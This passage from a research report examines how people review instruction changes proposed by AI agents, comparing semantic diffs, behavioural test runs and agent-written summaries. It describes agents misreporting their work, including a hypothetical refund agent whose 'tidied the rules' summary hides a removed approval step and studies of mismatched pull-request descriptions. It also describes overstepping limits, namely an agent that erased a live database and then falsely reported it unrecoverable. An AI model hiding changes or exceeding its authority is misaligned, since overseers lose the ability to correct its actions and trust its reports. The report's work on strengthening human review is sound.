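| Edits the participant started one at a time | 4 | 0.65 |
| Time taken | 5 min 41 s | 4 min 7 s |

Participants spent over a third more time with SemanticCommit, but their ratings of mental demand, effort and frustration didn't differ significantly between the tools. With only 12 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. When participants compared the tools directly, they rated Canvas slightly more demanding, and nine said SemanticCommit gave them more control. One participant found the confirmation steps excessive when there were few conflicts.

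Vaithilingam and colleagues conclude that agents should let people see what a change would affect before proposing specific edits. The study supports this as a way to get people involved, but it doesn't show that they made better decisions, because the researchers recorded whether participants finished in time and not how many conflicts remained in their lists. Canvas can also display a textual diff, so the experiment didn't compare textual with semantic diffs.

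Unlike reviewers, the participants were adding information themselves, so they had to engage with the list to finish the task. A reviewer can approve the agent's finished change with one click. A list of affected rules might prompt the reviewer to look more closely, or the reviewer might skip it.

The study also found that some participants didn't check what a tool hadn't flagged. Canvas failed to detect any conflicts in 18 cases, and in nine of these the participant accepted the result without further checks. With SemanticCommit, five of the 12 participants didn't review parts of the list that it hadn't flagged. Yet eight of the 12 had said they wouldn't trust an AI to make changes unless they checked them.

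### When the tool finds nothing

Skipping unflagged rules is risky because even models newer than GPT-4o miss some conflicts. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 with 12 coding rules. One rule required functions to preserve the type of number they receive, so a decimal such as 3.5 is acceptable. Another required them to reject invalid input, including "type violations". With all 12 rules, both models wrote a function that rejected 3.5. Without the rule about invalid input, their functions accepted 3.5 and returned the right answer.

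Mitsui then gave each model the rules and asked which ones conflicted with the rule about number types. In five attempts each, neither model named the rule about invalid input. This is a single conflict, and it is unusually hard to spot because the two rules share no vocabulary. But Mitsui also wrote a direct opposite for each of the 12 rules. Among the 11 pairs that applied to the test's coding tasks, one model identified the conflict in nine and the other in only five.

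Scores on standard tests may be better than this, because test designers prefer clear cases. For *ConInstruct* (2025), a test of how well models detect conflicting instructions, annotators revised any conflict that was open to dispute. For example, a request for 150 to 200 words didn't count as conflicting with a request to be brief, because "brief" has no definite limit. The changes reviewers most need help with, such as replacing "must" with "should", are often this vague.

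The harm from trusting the tool depends on how well the reviewer would have done alone. Suppose a reviewer who reads the whole file finds 60% of conflicts and acts on everything that a tool flags. Mitsui's weaker model would flag 5 of 11 conflicts, or 45%. If the reviewer still reads the rest as carefully as before, the two together find about 78%, assuming that they don't tend to miss the same conflicts. If the reviewer reads only what the tool flags, they find 45%, which is worse than having no tool. With the better model, which found 9 of 11, even a reviewer who reads only the flagged rules would find 82%. Developers would have to know the catch rates of both the reviewer and the tool to tell whether their semantic diff helps.

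The assumption that the mistakes are separate may be too optimistic. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, people did worse on the ones the classifier had missed. The overlap in mistakes could be larger still if the agent that wrote a change also compiles the semantic diff, since it may misread the rules in the same way both times. Mason argues that an agent shouldn't check its own instructions for contradictions, because it tends to reconcile them as it follows the instructions.

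Using several models might help, and Vaithilingam and colleagues suggest having them vote. Mason sent Claude Code's prompt to ten models in turn, telling each not to repeat what others had found, and later models reported different kinds of problems. In an October 2026 correction, Mason acknowledged that this instruction could explain the variety and that nobody had run the same test with a single model.

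A flagged conflict can also have no effect on behaviour. Where an existing rule asked for something the models already did by default, Mitsui added a rule that directly opposed it. Ten of the 12 opposing rules made no difference to the code the models wrote. To find out whether a conflict changes behaviour, someone has to run the agent with the old instructions and again with the new ones.

### Showing both

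For a small edit to a short file, a textual diff may be enough, because the reviewer can read everything and doesn't have to rely on a model's summary, which could leave something out. A semantic diff is more useful when the file is long, when an agent rewrites many lines at once, or when it changes a term that other rules use. Because the effects of these changes are the hardest for a reviewer to work out alone, the reviewer is also least able to notice when the semantic diff has missed one.

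Showing both the changed words and the changed meaning lets the reviewer check the model's description of the change. If each entry in the semantic diff links to the words behind it, a reviewer who reads that the $200 approval rule is gone can look at the deleted sentence. A prose summary is harder to check because it may not correspond to particular words. But showing both gives the reviewer more to read, and a busy reviewer may look only at the shorter list.

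A program can reduce that risk by comparing the two diffs. The textual diff contains every changed word, so the program can check whether each one belongs to an entry in the semantic diff and prominently display any that don't. If the model had overlooked the change from "must" to "should", the program would display those words. The check wouldn't help if the model had noticed the change but labelled it stylistic, so the display should include stylistic changes too.

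So far, the case for combining the displays rests on how each one works, not on measured catch rates. To test it, researchers could plant the same harmful changes for reviewers who see a textual diff, a semantic diff or both. They would need to include some changes that the semantic diff misses, because reviewers may stop looking for those.

Redefining a term can change the meaning of rules that don't appear in the textual diff, so those rules need a separate check. A program could list every rule that uses the term and let the reviewer decide which ones matter. The program would need some understanding of language, because a search for "small refund" would miss the refund agent's receipt rule, which is worded "unless the refund is small".

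## Can a reviewer be shown what the agent would do differently?

A behavioural diff can show a reviewer what the agent would do differently by comparing its actions on the same test cases under the old and new instructions. It can reveal effects that are hard to predict from the text, but it misses any that don't come up in the test cases. No study appears to have tested whether behavioural diffs help people reject harmful instruction changes, though a few have tested similar displays.

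Developers already want to know how a prompt edit changes behaviour. *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (2025) lists questions they ask after an edit, including whether the behaviour changed and whether it unexpectedly got worse. They often can't tell from the wording alone. *Prompting in the Wild* (2024), a study of prompts in software projects, found that edits did not consistently have their intended effect.

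### From test cases to a display

To try the tidier rule file before approving it, the refund agent's owner first needs a set of test cases. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a fixed set of core workflows and past failures, which a program reruns whenever the prompt changes. For the refund agent, these could be ordinary requests from its logs and any that once went wrong.

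A program then runs the agent on every case under both versions, so no one has to be paid to do it. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes one way to do this, called mock replay. The agent works through a past case again under a new prompt or model, but receives the recorded results of its earlier tool calls instead of contacting live systems. Mock replay fails if the new instructions lead the agent to look up something it didn't look up before, because the recording contains no result for that lookup.

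The program repeats each case several times, since an agent can act differently on two attempts with the same instructions. The results of ten runs per version might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Test request | Action to look for | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 refund, no receipt | Pays without asking for a receipt | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| $120 refund, no receipt | Asks for a receipt | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
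| $450 refund, with receipt | Gets a manager's approval | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| $30 refund, no order number | Asks for the order number | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The display can leave out the $30 refund without a receipt, because nothing changed. The $120 refund reveals the effect on the receipt rule.

### Separating real differences from chance

The missing order number is a harder case. If the agent were equally likely to ask for it under both versions, a gap as large as 10 of 10 runs against 7 of 10 would still occur about one time in five. With 40 runs per version, a gap of 40 against 28 would occur by chance about one time in 5,000. *AgentAssay* (2026), a system for testing agents after changes to their prompts or models, therefore has three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. It also stops repeating a test once the evidence is strong enough, which cut the number of runs by 78%.

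Testing many cases can also produce false alarms. If a program flags any difference that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, it could flag about five out of 100 cases in which nothing has changed. Comparing two runs of the old instructions shows how many false alarms to expect, because any differences between them are random.

Actions are fairly easy to count, but differences in free text are harder to find. *What's the Difference?* (Hedderich, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Spotlight, a tool for finding them. Spotlight collects many answers, typically 500, to each of two prompts and searches for token patterns, which are sets of words or word fragments that occur together more often in one group of answers than in the other. Its search method, Premise, uses an idea from data compression. It keeps a pattern only if recording it shortens a full description of the texts, which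 excludes most coincidences. A person then reads the answers that contain the pattern to work out what it means.

Spotlight found large effects from edits that most reviewers would readily approve. The researchers asked a model 500 opinion questions in several formats. About half the answers agreed with the stated opinion when a line break separated the parts of the prompt or when the researchers added extra spaces, but 92% disagreed when a double bar (||) separated the parts. In another test, a model wrote stories about a doctor, and 73% of the doctors were women. When the doctor was named Smith, 499 out of 500 were men.

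In a test with known differences between two groups of texts, Premise detected the difference when 70% of the doctors in one group were men, compared with 50% in the other, but not when 60% were. It needed about 50 texts per group, while some simpler methods needed ten, and it missed many rarer patterns. It also compares only words, so a separate program would have to check whether an agent skips an approval without mentioning it.

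People reading the texts unaided did poorly too. Hedderich and colleagues showed 47 people two groups of ten short texts and asked what differed between them. Without a token pattern, fewer than 60% noticed a difference in the doctor's gender, and only 25% noticed a difference in the crops in a harvest description. The crops were the only real difference between the harvest texts, but 54% of these participants reported others, such as farm size. Showing participants the right pattern significantly raised the share who found the real difference, but 43% still reported false ones. A reviewer who tests an instruction change by reading a few answers could easily miss real differences and report false ones.

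### What a single score hides

Many teams summarise a comparison as one number, such as the share of tests passed. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how much this leaves out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did 49 software tasks once with a relevant skill and once without. With the skill, the average pass rate rose by only 0.3 percentage points, and the pass rate didn't change in 45 of the tasks.

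The average change was small partly because gains and losses cancelled out. Three tasks improved by 18.2, 14.3 and 4.0 points, and one got worse by 20. The net gain was 16.5 points, or about 0.3 points per task across 49 tasks. Some changes were also hidden because the score had little room to rise in 37 tasks, where the agent already passed at least 90% of the tests without the skill.

When the researchers compared the agent's steps rather than its scores, they found 696 differences in what it read, wrote or ran. Their program matched these to five patterns, some helpful and some harmful, and counted 522 matches. A skill can both help and harm in the same task. For example, it may lead the agent to the right file but also prompt it to write an extra file that nobody asked for. On the task that gained 14.3 points, the agent also used 22 times as much text with the skill as without it.

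With one run per condition, nobody can tell how many of the 696 differences the skills caused, because two runs without a skill would also have differed. The scores were also useful because the pattern detectors missed the only task that got worse. In that task, the skill ended with a step to commit and document the work, and the agent stopped there instead of going on to test the result. A reviewer would need both the score and the changed steps to understand what happened.

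### Naming the targets and controls in advance

*AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that uses such comparisons to decide which changes to keep. The AskALCF system answers questions from users of the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. A second part of the system diagnoses why answers failed, for instance because documentation was missing or a prompt was poor. The team used the procedure to improve this second part's rules and prompts.

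A reviewer picks a recurring error and proposes one limited change. Before testing it, the reviewer lists target cases, which should improve, and control cases, which should stay the same. The team accepts the change only if both predictions hold. Listing the cases in advance prevents anyone from searching the results for something that got better.

The team tested 12 changes this way, accepted three and rejected nine. Experts had labelled 150 cases with the correct diagnosis, and the number on which the system agreed with them rose from 108 to 123. On the 52 cases the team had kept out of the design work, it rose from 35 to 40, a gain so small that it could be partly luck.

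The team also measured random variation by making an edit that didn't alter the meaning. The edit changed 9 of 171 diagnoses in one run and 11 in another, and only two diagnoses changed in both runs. The second and third accepted changes each raised agreement by three cases, so total agreement alone would have been weak evidence for them.

A separate experiment with the assistant's own prompt shows why the unchanged version needs a second run. The edit was meant to stop the assistant from asking users unnecessary questions. On a set of 288 user questions, Claude Opus 4.8 asked for clarification 145 times with the old prompt, 128 times when the team reran it, and 101 times with the new one. With only the first run of the old prompt for comparison, a reviewer would attribute a drop of 44 requests to the edit, even though the count fell by 17 between the two runs of the old prompt.

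With the new prompt, cases in which the assistant should have asked which computer the user meant, but didn't, rose from 4 to 9 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 17 to 24 with GPT-5.6. The control cases also changed, so the team couldn't tell whether the new instruction was responsible or any change to the prompt would have had a similar effect. Jiang and colleagues left the decision to experts and had not put the new prompt into service. People proposed the changes to the diagnostic rules, so the results don't show how well the procedure would handle a stream of proposals from an agent.

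### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a change alters the agent's behaviour in a fraction p of real cases, and the owner tests n cases drawn independently from real use. Each case has a probability of 1 − p of missing the effect, so all n miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one case reveals it is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of real cases affected | Chance of seeing it in 20 cases | Chance of seeing it in 100 cases | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
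|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 2,995 |

Detecting a rare effect takes roughly 3/p test cases, where p is the share of cases it affects. A trial of 20 cases will usually reveal an effect that occurs with 1 in 10 customers, but will usually miss one that occurs with 1 in 100.

The formula assumes that an affected case always shows the effect. If the agent behaves differently in only half of its attempts at an affected case, a reviewer who runs each case once would need 598 cases instead of 299. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Testing 299 requests for refunds under $50 would not show how the agent handles the $450 refund.

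Choosing test cases deliberately can reveal failures with far fewer cases. Lee and Kahng (2025), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, had a model write test comments for a content moderation prompt and compared the resulting answers with fixed moderation policies. Typical comments exposed a failure about 3% of the time, while comments aimed at the prompt's unclear points did so 64% of the time. At those rates, a 95% chance of finding at least one failure requires 96 typical comments or three targeted ones. For an instruction change, a semantic diff could suggest where to aim. If it shows that "small refund" now covers $50 to $500, the program can create requests in that range. The owner still needs ordinary cases, because targeted ones can't show how often a problem will occur in real use.

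### Who chooses the cases, and who pays for them

Even a large set of cases can leave out the kind that matters, as happened with the word limits in Claude Code's system prompt. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to that prompt. It also promised to release riskier changes gradually, which exposes them to real requests while limiting how many users a mistake can affect.

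The choice of test cases is a particular concern when the agent that proposes a change also picks them. Even an honest agent will probably think of the situations that led to its proposal. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* describes a tool that helps people write tests for a skill. Separate agents can then compare the results of two versions without knowing which is which. This should keep them from favouring the newer version, but they still see only the cases someone gave them. A safer set would include past failures and ordinary requests that the proposing agent can't change.

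Repeated runs are expensive. Running 299 cases five times under each of two versions takes 2,990 runs. Zhou and colleagues had planned to run 17 tasks three times per condition, but because of the cost they ran all 49 tasks once instead. This gave them a wider variety of tasks, but they could no longer measure how much the results varied by chance. If AgentAssay's saving of 78% applied here, the test would take about 660 runs. A company might accept that for a refund policy, but a user probably wouldn't for one memory note.

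Many developers therefore test informally. One practitioner told Lee and Kahng that three developers would try about 100 queries over one to two hours and keep the prompt if the results looked good. Another team could manage a formal human review of outputs only about once a month. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) found that the coding agent Qwen Code had automated tests to check whether its software worked, but none to check how well the agent did its tasks from one version to the next. *Instruction Bleed* (2026), which studies how adding one block of instructions can disturb behaviour governed by another, found no such tests in any of the systems it examined.

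The reviewer's time is limited as well. If 10% of 299 cases changed, the reviewer would have about 30 pairs of results to read. People in Hedderich's pilot study said they could carefully read at most ten texts per group, each around 30 words, before feeling overwhelmed. An agent's record of a single task can be far longer than one of those texts.

### Do people decide better with it?

The evidence is encouraging but indirect. Lee and Kahng had 16 people write moderation prompts, once with a basic editor and once with a system that generated test cases, suggested edits and displayed old and new answers side by side. With the full system, the model's decisions matched the participants' own more closely, scoring 0.69 instead of 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The display may explain only part of the improvement, since the system also helped write the prompts. In addition, the participants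 were making their own changes rather than approving someone else's.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studied approval, but only of single actions. Its 80 participants approved 55.0% of unsafe actions with an ordinary prompt, 32.5% with a full log of events, and 24.2% when the same facts came with a statement of the action's consequence. Most of the improvement came from having more information. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance, because the adjusted estimate ranges from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more.

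People who can see how a model would behave may still accept every change suggested to them. In *PolicyPad* (2025), groups of experts wrote policies for a model and could immediately try out a model that followed them. This helped them notice when the model overstepped its role. Yet they accepted every policy statement the system suggested, including some they considered imperfect, partly because the suggestions gave them ideas for other statements.

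*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) reports the closest test. In it, 280 people corrected an agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava in a simple computer game. After each round, the program offered an updated agent, which could be better or worse than the old one. Most participants watched the two play side by side and decided whether to accept the update. One group saw the board on which they had corrected the agent, and another saw the board on which the two agents' scores differed most.

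When an update made the agent worse overall, people who saw the most contrasting board made the right choice 72.7% of the time. People who saw the original board did so 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. An update can improve play on one board and harm it on most others, so they may have judged carefully and still chosen wrongly. Both groups were equally satisfied with what they saw, so asking reviewers whether they like a display won't reveal this problem.

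An agent that controls a game piece is very different from one that follows written rules. The program could also pick the most contrasting board because it knew the scoring system, and few instruction files come with a scoring system. But a program can still look for the cases in which the agent's actions would change most, and the experiment suggests that replaying only the case behind a proposal is risky. Suppose the refund agent proposed its new rules after a customer complained about having to find a receipt for a $60 purchase. Replaying that complaint would show a clear improvement, but replaying the $450 refund would show that the agent no longer asks a manager.

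## When does a summary hide the change that matters?

A summary hides the change that matters when it leaves that change out or describes it too vaguely to make a reviewer question it, and it can do so even if every sentence is true. Language models' summaries often leave out important facts, and reviewers who start from an AI's text tend to focus on what it highlights. No study appears to have measured how often such summaries lead reviewers to approve harmful instruction changes.

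### Why reviewers rely on summaries

Reviewers turn to summaries when they don't have time to read everything. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 47% said that a pull request they reviewed was too large at least half the time, and 35% said that they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted at least half the time. Among developers who used AI for review, 79% used it to understand a pull request. In interviews, developers said they used AI this way more often when the code was unfamiliar or the pull request was large. In those cases they are also least able to notice what a summary leaves out.

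Instruction changes often arrive alongside other changes. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, examined 2,870 pull requests that changed files such as AGENTS.md and SKILL.md in popular public projects. Of these, 69% also changed other files, typically four. In a third, reviewers commented on the pull request but not on the instruction file. About 72% of the pull requests drew no comment that evaluated the instruction change. The share among all such pull requests is probably higher, because the sample included only those with at least one comment from someone other than the author.

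The AI reviewers summarized the change without judging it in 39.5% of their comments on the instruction changes. Someone who sees such a comment may assume that the AI has checked the file.

### How a true summary can mislead

The simplest way a summary can hide an important change is by leaving it out. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that a summary can agree with its source throughout and still omit a condition, quantity or qualification that the reader needs. Checking each sentence of the summary for errors therefore won't reveal the omission.

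A summary can mention a serious edit but make it look trivial. "Fixed typos and adjusted limits" gives a new spending limit the same weight as a spelling correction. Verbs such as "updated", "clarified" and "streamlined" have a similar effect because they don't show whether a rule became stricter or looser.

A summary can hide a change by stating its aim instead of its effect. *Rasoi* is a tool that displays an agent's changes to a program as a visual diff. According to *Rasoi* (2026), one developer asked an agent to make a system "more robust" and then noticed that the agent had also removed a short sound that warned users. A summary that read "made the system more robust" would have repeated the request without mentioning that the warning sound was gone.

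The refund agent could do all of this by reporting "Tidied the refund rules and updated a definition so that customers get their money sooner", which doesn't reveal that a $450 refund no longer needs a manager's approval.

### Descriptions that don't match the change

Coding agents write a description for each pull request, so researchers can compare a large number of descriptions with the actual changes. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, did this for 23,247 pull requests by five agents. They scored each description from 0 to 1:

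score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope score measures whether the length of the description suits how much code changed. The file-type score falls if the description mentions, for example, tests when no test file changed. The task-type score depends on whether the wording suits the kind of task, such as a bug fix. Gong and colleagues counted any score below 0.61 as a strong mismatch.

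Two of the researchers judged 600 pull requests by hand to validate the measure. The measure flagged 55% of the descriptions they considered clearly misaligned (its recall), and 74% of the descriptions it flagged were clearly misaligned (its precision).

Across the whole collection, 406 pull requests (1.7%) had a strong mismatch. The rate ranged from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The researchers also classified 432 mismatches by hand, including partial ones. The description claimed changes the agent hadn't made in 45.4% of them, understated the scope of the change in 22.0%, and was generic or unfinished text in 18.8%.

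A summary that understates the scope of a change is the closest of these to a hidden edit. This was the most common fault in refactoring, where programmers reorganise code without meaning to change what it does, and made up 40.5% of the mismatches there. An agent that describes its edit to a rule file as "tidying" similarly implies that nothing important will change.

Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with a strong mismatch and 80.0% of the others. Most of the mismatched ones came from Copilot, however, and the gap is much smaller without them. The last row of this table follows from the study's counts:

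| Agent | Accepted, strong mismatch | Accepted, all others |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 28.3% of 406 | 80.0% of 22,841 |
| Copilot | 3.4% of 234 | 59.4% of 2,441 |
| The other four | 62% of 172 | 82% of 20,400 |

Many of Copilot's mismatches may have been unfinished drafts. In 74% of those that the researchers classified, the description claimed changes that didn't exist. The researchers advise reviewers to check for an empty diff and for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress). A maintainer can reject an empty pull request without comparing it to its description. But mismatched pull requests were still less likely to be accepted after the researchers adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change.

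These acceptance rates don't show whether reviewers notice subtle omissions. The measure had a recall of 0.55, so it missed almost half of even the clear mismatches and counted them among the "others", which maintainers usually accepted. Leaving a single edit out of a description would barely affect its score. A description of suitable length that named the right files and kind of task would score well even if it didn't mention that "must" had become "should".

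Acceptance also doesn't show that anyone compared the description with the code. Duma and colleagues found that most pull requests in the larger collection these came from had no recorded review. Where people did review agents' work, they may have overlooked less visible faults. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found nearly twice as much redundancy in agents' pull requests as in human ones, yet reviewers responded to the agents' work with fewer negative emotions. This is consistent with reviewers missing the redundancy, though they may have noticed it and stayed polite.

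### Descriptions that match on the whole

Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, finding that agents' descriptions are generally consistent with their edits. They compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people, using two language models to estimate how close each description was in meaning to its code. The average similarity was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people on one model, and 0.83 and 0.78 on the other.

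That conclusion is compatible with the 1.7% figure, since most descriptions can match their changes well while a few don't. But Ogenrwot and Businge studied only merged pull requests, and maintainers had rejected most pull requests with a strong mismatch. Overall similarity is also a poor test for omissions, because leaving out one edit hardly changes the average meaning of a long description.

Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found that whether agents describe code changes better than people do depends on how much they have to describe. Agents' messages about individual commits matched the code more closely, with a median similarity of 0.72 against 0.68 for people. Their descriptions of whole pull requests scored slightly lower than people's, at 0.86 against 0.88. The pull request scores compared the description with the commit messages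 rather than the code, so an edit missing from both would not have lowered the score.

### How often models leave things out

Medical research measures omissions more directly. Hospitals use language models to summarise patients' records, and clinicians can check what is missing. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 147 such summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations, meaning statements that the record didn't support. It also cites an evaluation of emergency department summaries by the older model GPT-4, in which 47% of summaries contained omissions and 42% contained hallucinations.

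Lin and colleagues built a tool to find omissions in AI summaries of patient records. They trained a model on the records of 5,000 hospital stays and the summaries clinicians had written for them, so that it learned which sentences a clinician would normally include. For a new patient, this model ranks the sentences in the record, and a language model checks whether the AI's summary covers the top 100. The tool then lists any that are missing.

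Two clinicians reviewed the tool's ten strongest candidates for meaningful omissions from each of 25 summaries. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 of the ten, compared with 3.3 when a language model ranked the sentences. Requiring both clinicians to agree would have been a stricter test, but a typical summary evidently lacked several facts that a doctor would want.

A summary of an instruction change is easier to check for completeness than a summary of a hospital stay. The records of a hospital stay in this study averaged about 580 sentences, most of which don't belong in a summary, whereas a diff contains only what changed. Deciding which edits matter may be harder, because there is no collection of good summaries of instruction changes for a model to learn from.

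General methods for detecting omissions remain weak. Karkehabadi and colleagues take a fact in the source, such as "nearly three quarters", and replace it with "nearly two thirds". They then measure how much less likely a language model considers the existing summary:

Δ = ℓ(summary | original source) − ℓ(summary | altered source)

ℓ is the average log-probability per word or word fragment in the summary. If the summary includes the fact, altering the source should make the summary less likely, so Δ should be large. If the summary omits it, Δ should be close to zero.

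The method was tested on 80 pairs of summaries, in which one summary included a given fact and the other omitted it. It scored between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that only compared texts scored 0.64. But rewording the fact without changing its meaning also raised Δ, and correcting for this in a simpler version of the method lowered that version's score to about 0.6. This kind of checker is not yet reliable enough to find a condition missing from a summary of a rule change.

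### What reviewers do with an AI's review

A controlled experiment shows how an AI's text can direct a reviewer's attention. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted faults in small programs and had 29 developers review them. The developers did 24 reviews without help, 24 starting from a review by GPT-4, and 24 starting from a review that listed every planted fault.

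GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted faults on average. Developers who started from these reviews reported a median of 50% of the faults, the same as developers who worked alone. They added few faults to the ones GPT-4 had listed. If they had searched as thoroughly as the developers who worked alone and added GPT-4's findings, they would have reported about 71%, assuming that people and GPT-4 don't tend to miss the same faults.

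Developers who were given GPT-4's review reported more problems than developers without help, an average of 11.8 compared with 7.7, but the extra ones were mostly minor. They kept 89% of GPT-4's points and concentrated on the lines covered in its review. Across all their reviews, they commented on 371 different lines, while developers without help commented on 484.

Developers who received the complete list usually reported every planted fault. But even they saved no time, because they had to check each comment against the code. Neither kind of AI review made developers more confident.

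A current model would find more faults than GPT-4 did, so the narrowing of attention would do less harm. A summary also differs from a review because it describes changes instead of listing problems. But a summary that mentions three out of four edits could draw attention away from the fourth in the same way.

Developers' impressions are more positive. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. Yet those who used AI for review did not find it easier to keep up with the number of pull requests. People who worked with editable summaries of code in *NaturalEdit* (2025) said the summaries helped them understand a model's edits and gave them a greater sense of control. Neither study tested whether participants caught more faults.

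Reviewers may even prefer the riskier arrangement, in which they see the AI's review first. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that developers in a field experiment at the company WirelessCar generally preferred an AI review at the outset to one they could ask for, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after people have submitted their own comments.

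A one-word verdict such as "pass" is also a summary, and it can hide concerns that the AI raised in its review. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on code changes that looked right but were wrong. In 163 reviews, the model described a specific concern about how the code worked and still passed the change. Someone who saw only the verdicts could not have told these reviews from another 106 in which the model passed the change without raising any concern.

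### Whether explanations help

An agent's reasons for a change might help a reviewer judge it or just make it more persuasive. In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes later work with language models in which explanations again increased reliance, while links to sources helped people reject wrong answers. Both explanations and links made people less willing to ask follow-up questions. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they do little to support the answer.

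In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer questions about skin conditions, first alone and then with an AI's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

The harmful changes were concentrated where a source seemed to support the AI. Among cases where the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 where they judged that no source supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

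The trial doesn't prove that the sources caused the errors. The numbers are small, and no group saw the same answers without sources. The physicians also decided whether a source was supportive, so those already inclined to agree may have read the sources more generously. The trial does show that physicians could read the evidence and still be wrongly persuaded.

An agent's reason for changing an instruction can also persuade a reviewer without describing what the change does. For example, an agent might add "when time allows" to an instruction to run tests and give the reason "Skipping tests saves time on small fixes", although the new wording would let it skip tests on large changes too. Showing the reason and the effect separately would at least make them harder to confuse.

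### Remedies and their evidence

**A line for every edit** would keep a summary from leaving out changes or grouping them together. A program can check that each changed passage has a line, as it can for the entries in a semantic diff. Pham and Ghaleb's results suggest that agents would write these lines more accurately than a single overall description. But a line can still be vague, and a rewrite of a whole file might produce more lines than anyone would read. No one appears to have tested whether reviewers catch more with this format.

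**Links to the exact text** have some support from the research on sources. A link in a summary of an instruction change is stronger evidence than a medical citation, because it leads to the change itself rather than to a document that may not support the claim. But an edit that the summary omits has no link, and many links could make an incomplete summary look checked. Links therefore work best when the summary also has a line for every edit.

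**A summariser separate from the proposer** has no stake in the change and may notice what the proposer missed, but tests of AI reviewers suggest that separation is not enough. Yang and colleagues collected 1,912 valid concerns that people had raised about instruction files in 446 pull requests. They then had three coding agents review the same pull requests with access to the full projects. Codex raised 1.3% of the concerns, Claude Code 3.2% and OpenCode 3.9%. Together they raised 6.9%.

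The scoring was strict, since an agent had to raise the same concern as the human reviewer. Two people reviewing the same file might also share very few concerns, and the study gives no comparable figure for them. But the missed concerns weren't trivial, since authors had acted on 71% of those that all three agents missed, where the outcome was known. In one case, the human reviewer objected that a file referred to a directory that didn't exist, while OpenCode praised the file's folder structure.

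In several cases, an AI reviewer followed the file it was supposed to check because the program had loaded that file as the reviewer's own instructions, so a separate summariser should receive the proposed text only as material to describe. Describing a change accurately may be easier than judging whether a rule should exist, so the low scores don't apply directly to summarising. Using a separate summariser for instruction changes is still only a proposal.

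Fixed fields in the summary would require the agent to state whether it had changed any permissions, limits or required approvals. The agent could then no longer omit such a change without making a false statement. If it entered "none" under limits, for example, a program could search the diff for changed numbers and flag the contradiction.

The evidence for fixed fields comes from pull request templates and concerns speed more than accuracy. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) cites research that links templates to shorter reviews and fewer comments. Fewer comments could mean that the description answered reviewers' questions or that reviewers looked less closely. In the paper's own analysis of about 80,000 pull requests, a statement of what feedback the author wanted was the element that best predicted acceptance and engagement.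 An agent could likewise ask the reviewer to check a new limit, though this might draw attention away from everything else.

Agents can also fill in a form without providing any information. Almost a fifth of the mismatches that Gong and colleagues classified were generic or unfinished text. They advise people who use agents to avoid template-based prompts, and they recommend automatic checks for mismatches before a pull request reaches a reviewer, but they didn't test any such checks.

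**Approval tied to the exact text** addresses another risk, that the text that takes effect differs from the text the reviewer saw. In the design described in UT Austin's lecture *Authorization you build*, the program computes a digest of the proposal, a short code that changes if even one character does, and stores it with the approver's identity and an expiry time. Before applying the change, the program computes the digest again and stops if the two differ. It also checks that nothing the decision depended on has changed, and afterwards it records what actually happened.

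The lecture's motivating case is an incident in July 2025, when an agent on the programming platform Replit erased a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The agent then falsely reported that the data could not be restored. The design therefore doesn't count an agent's own report as evidence of what it did.

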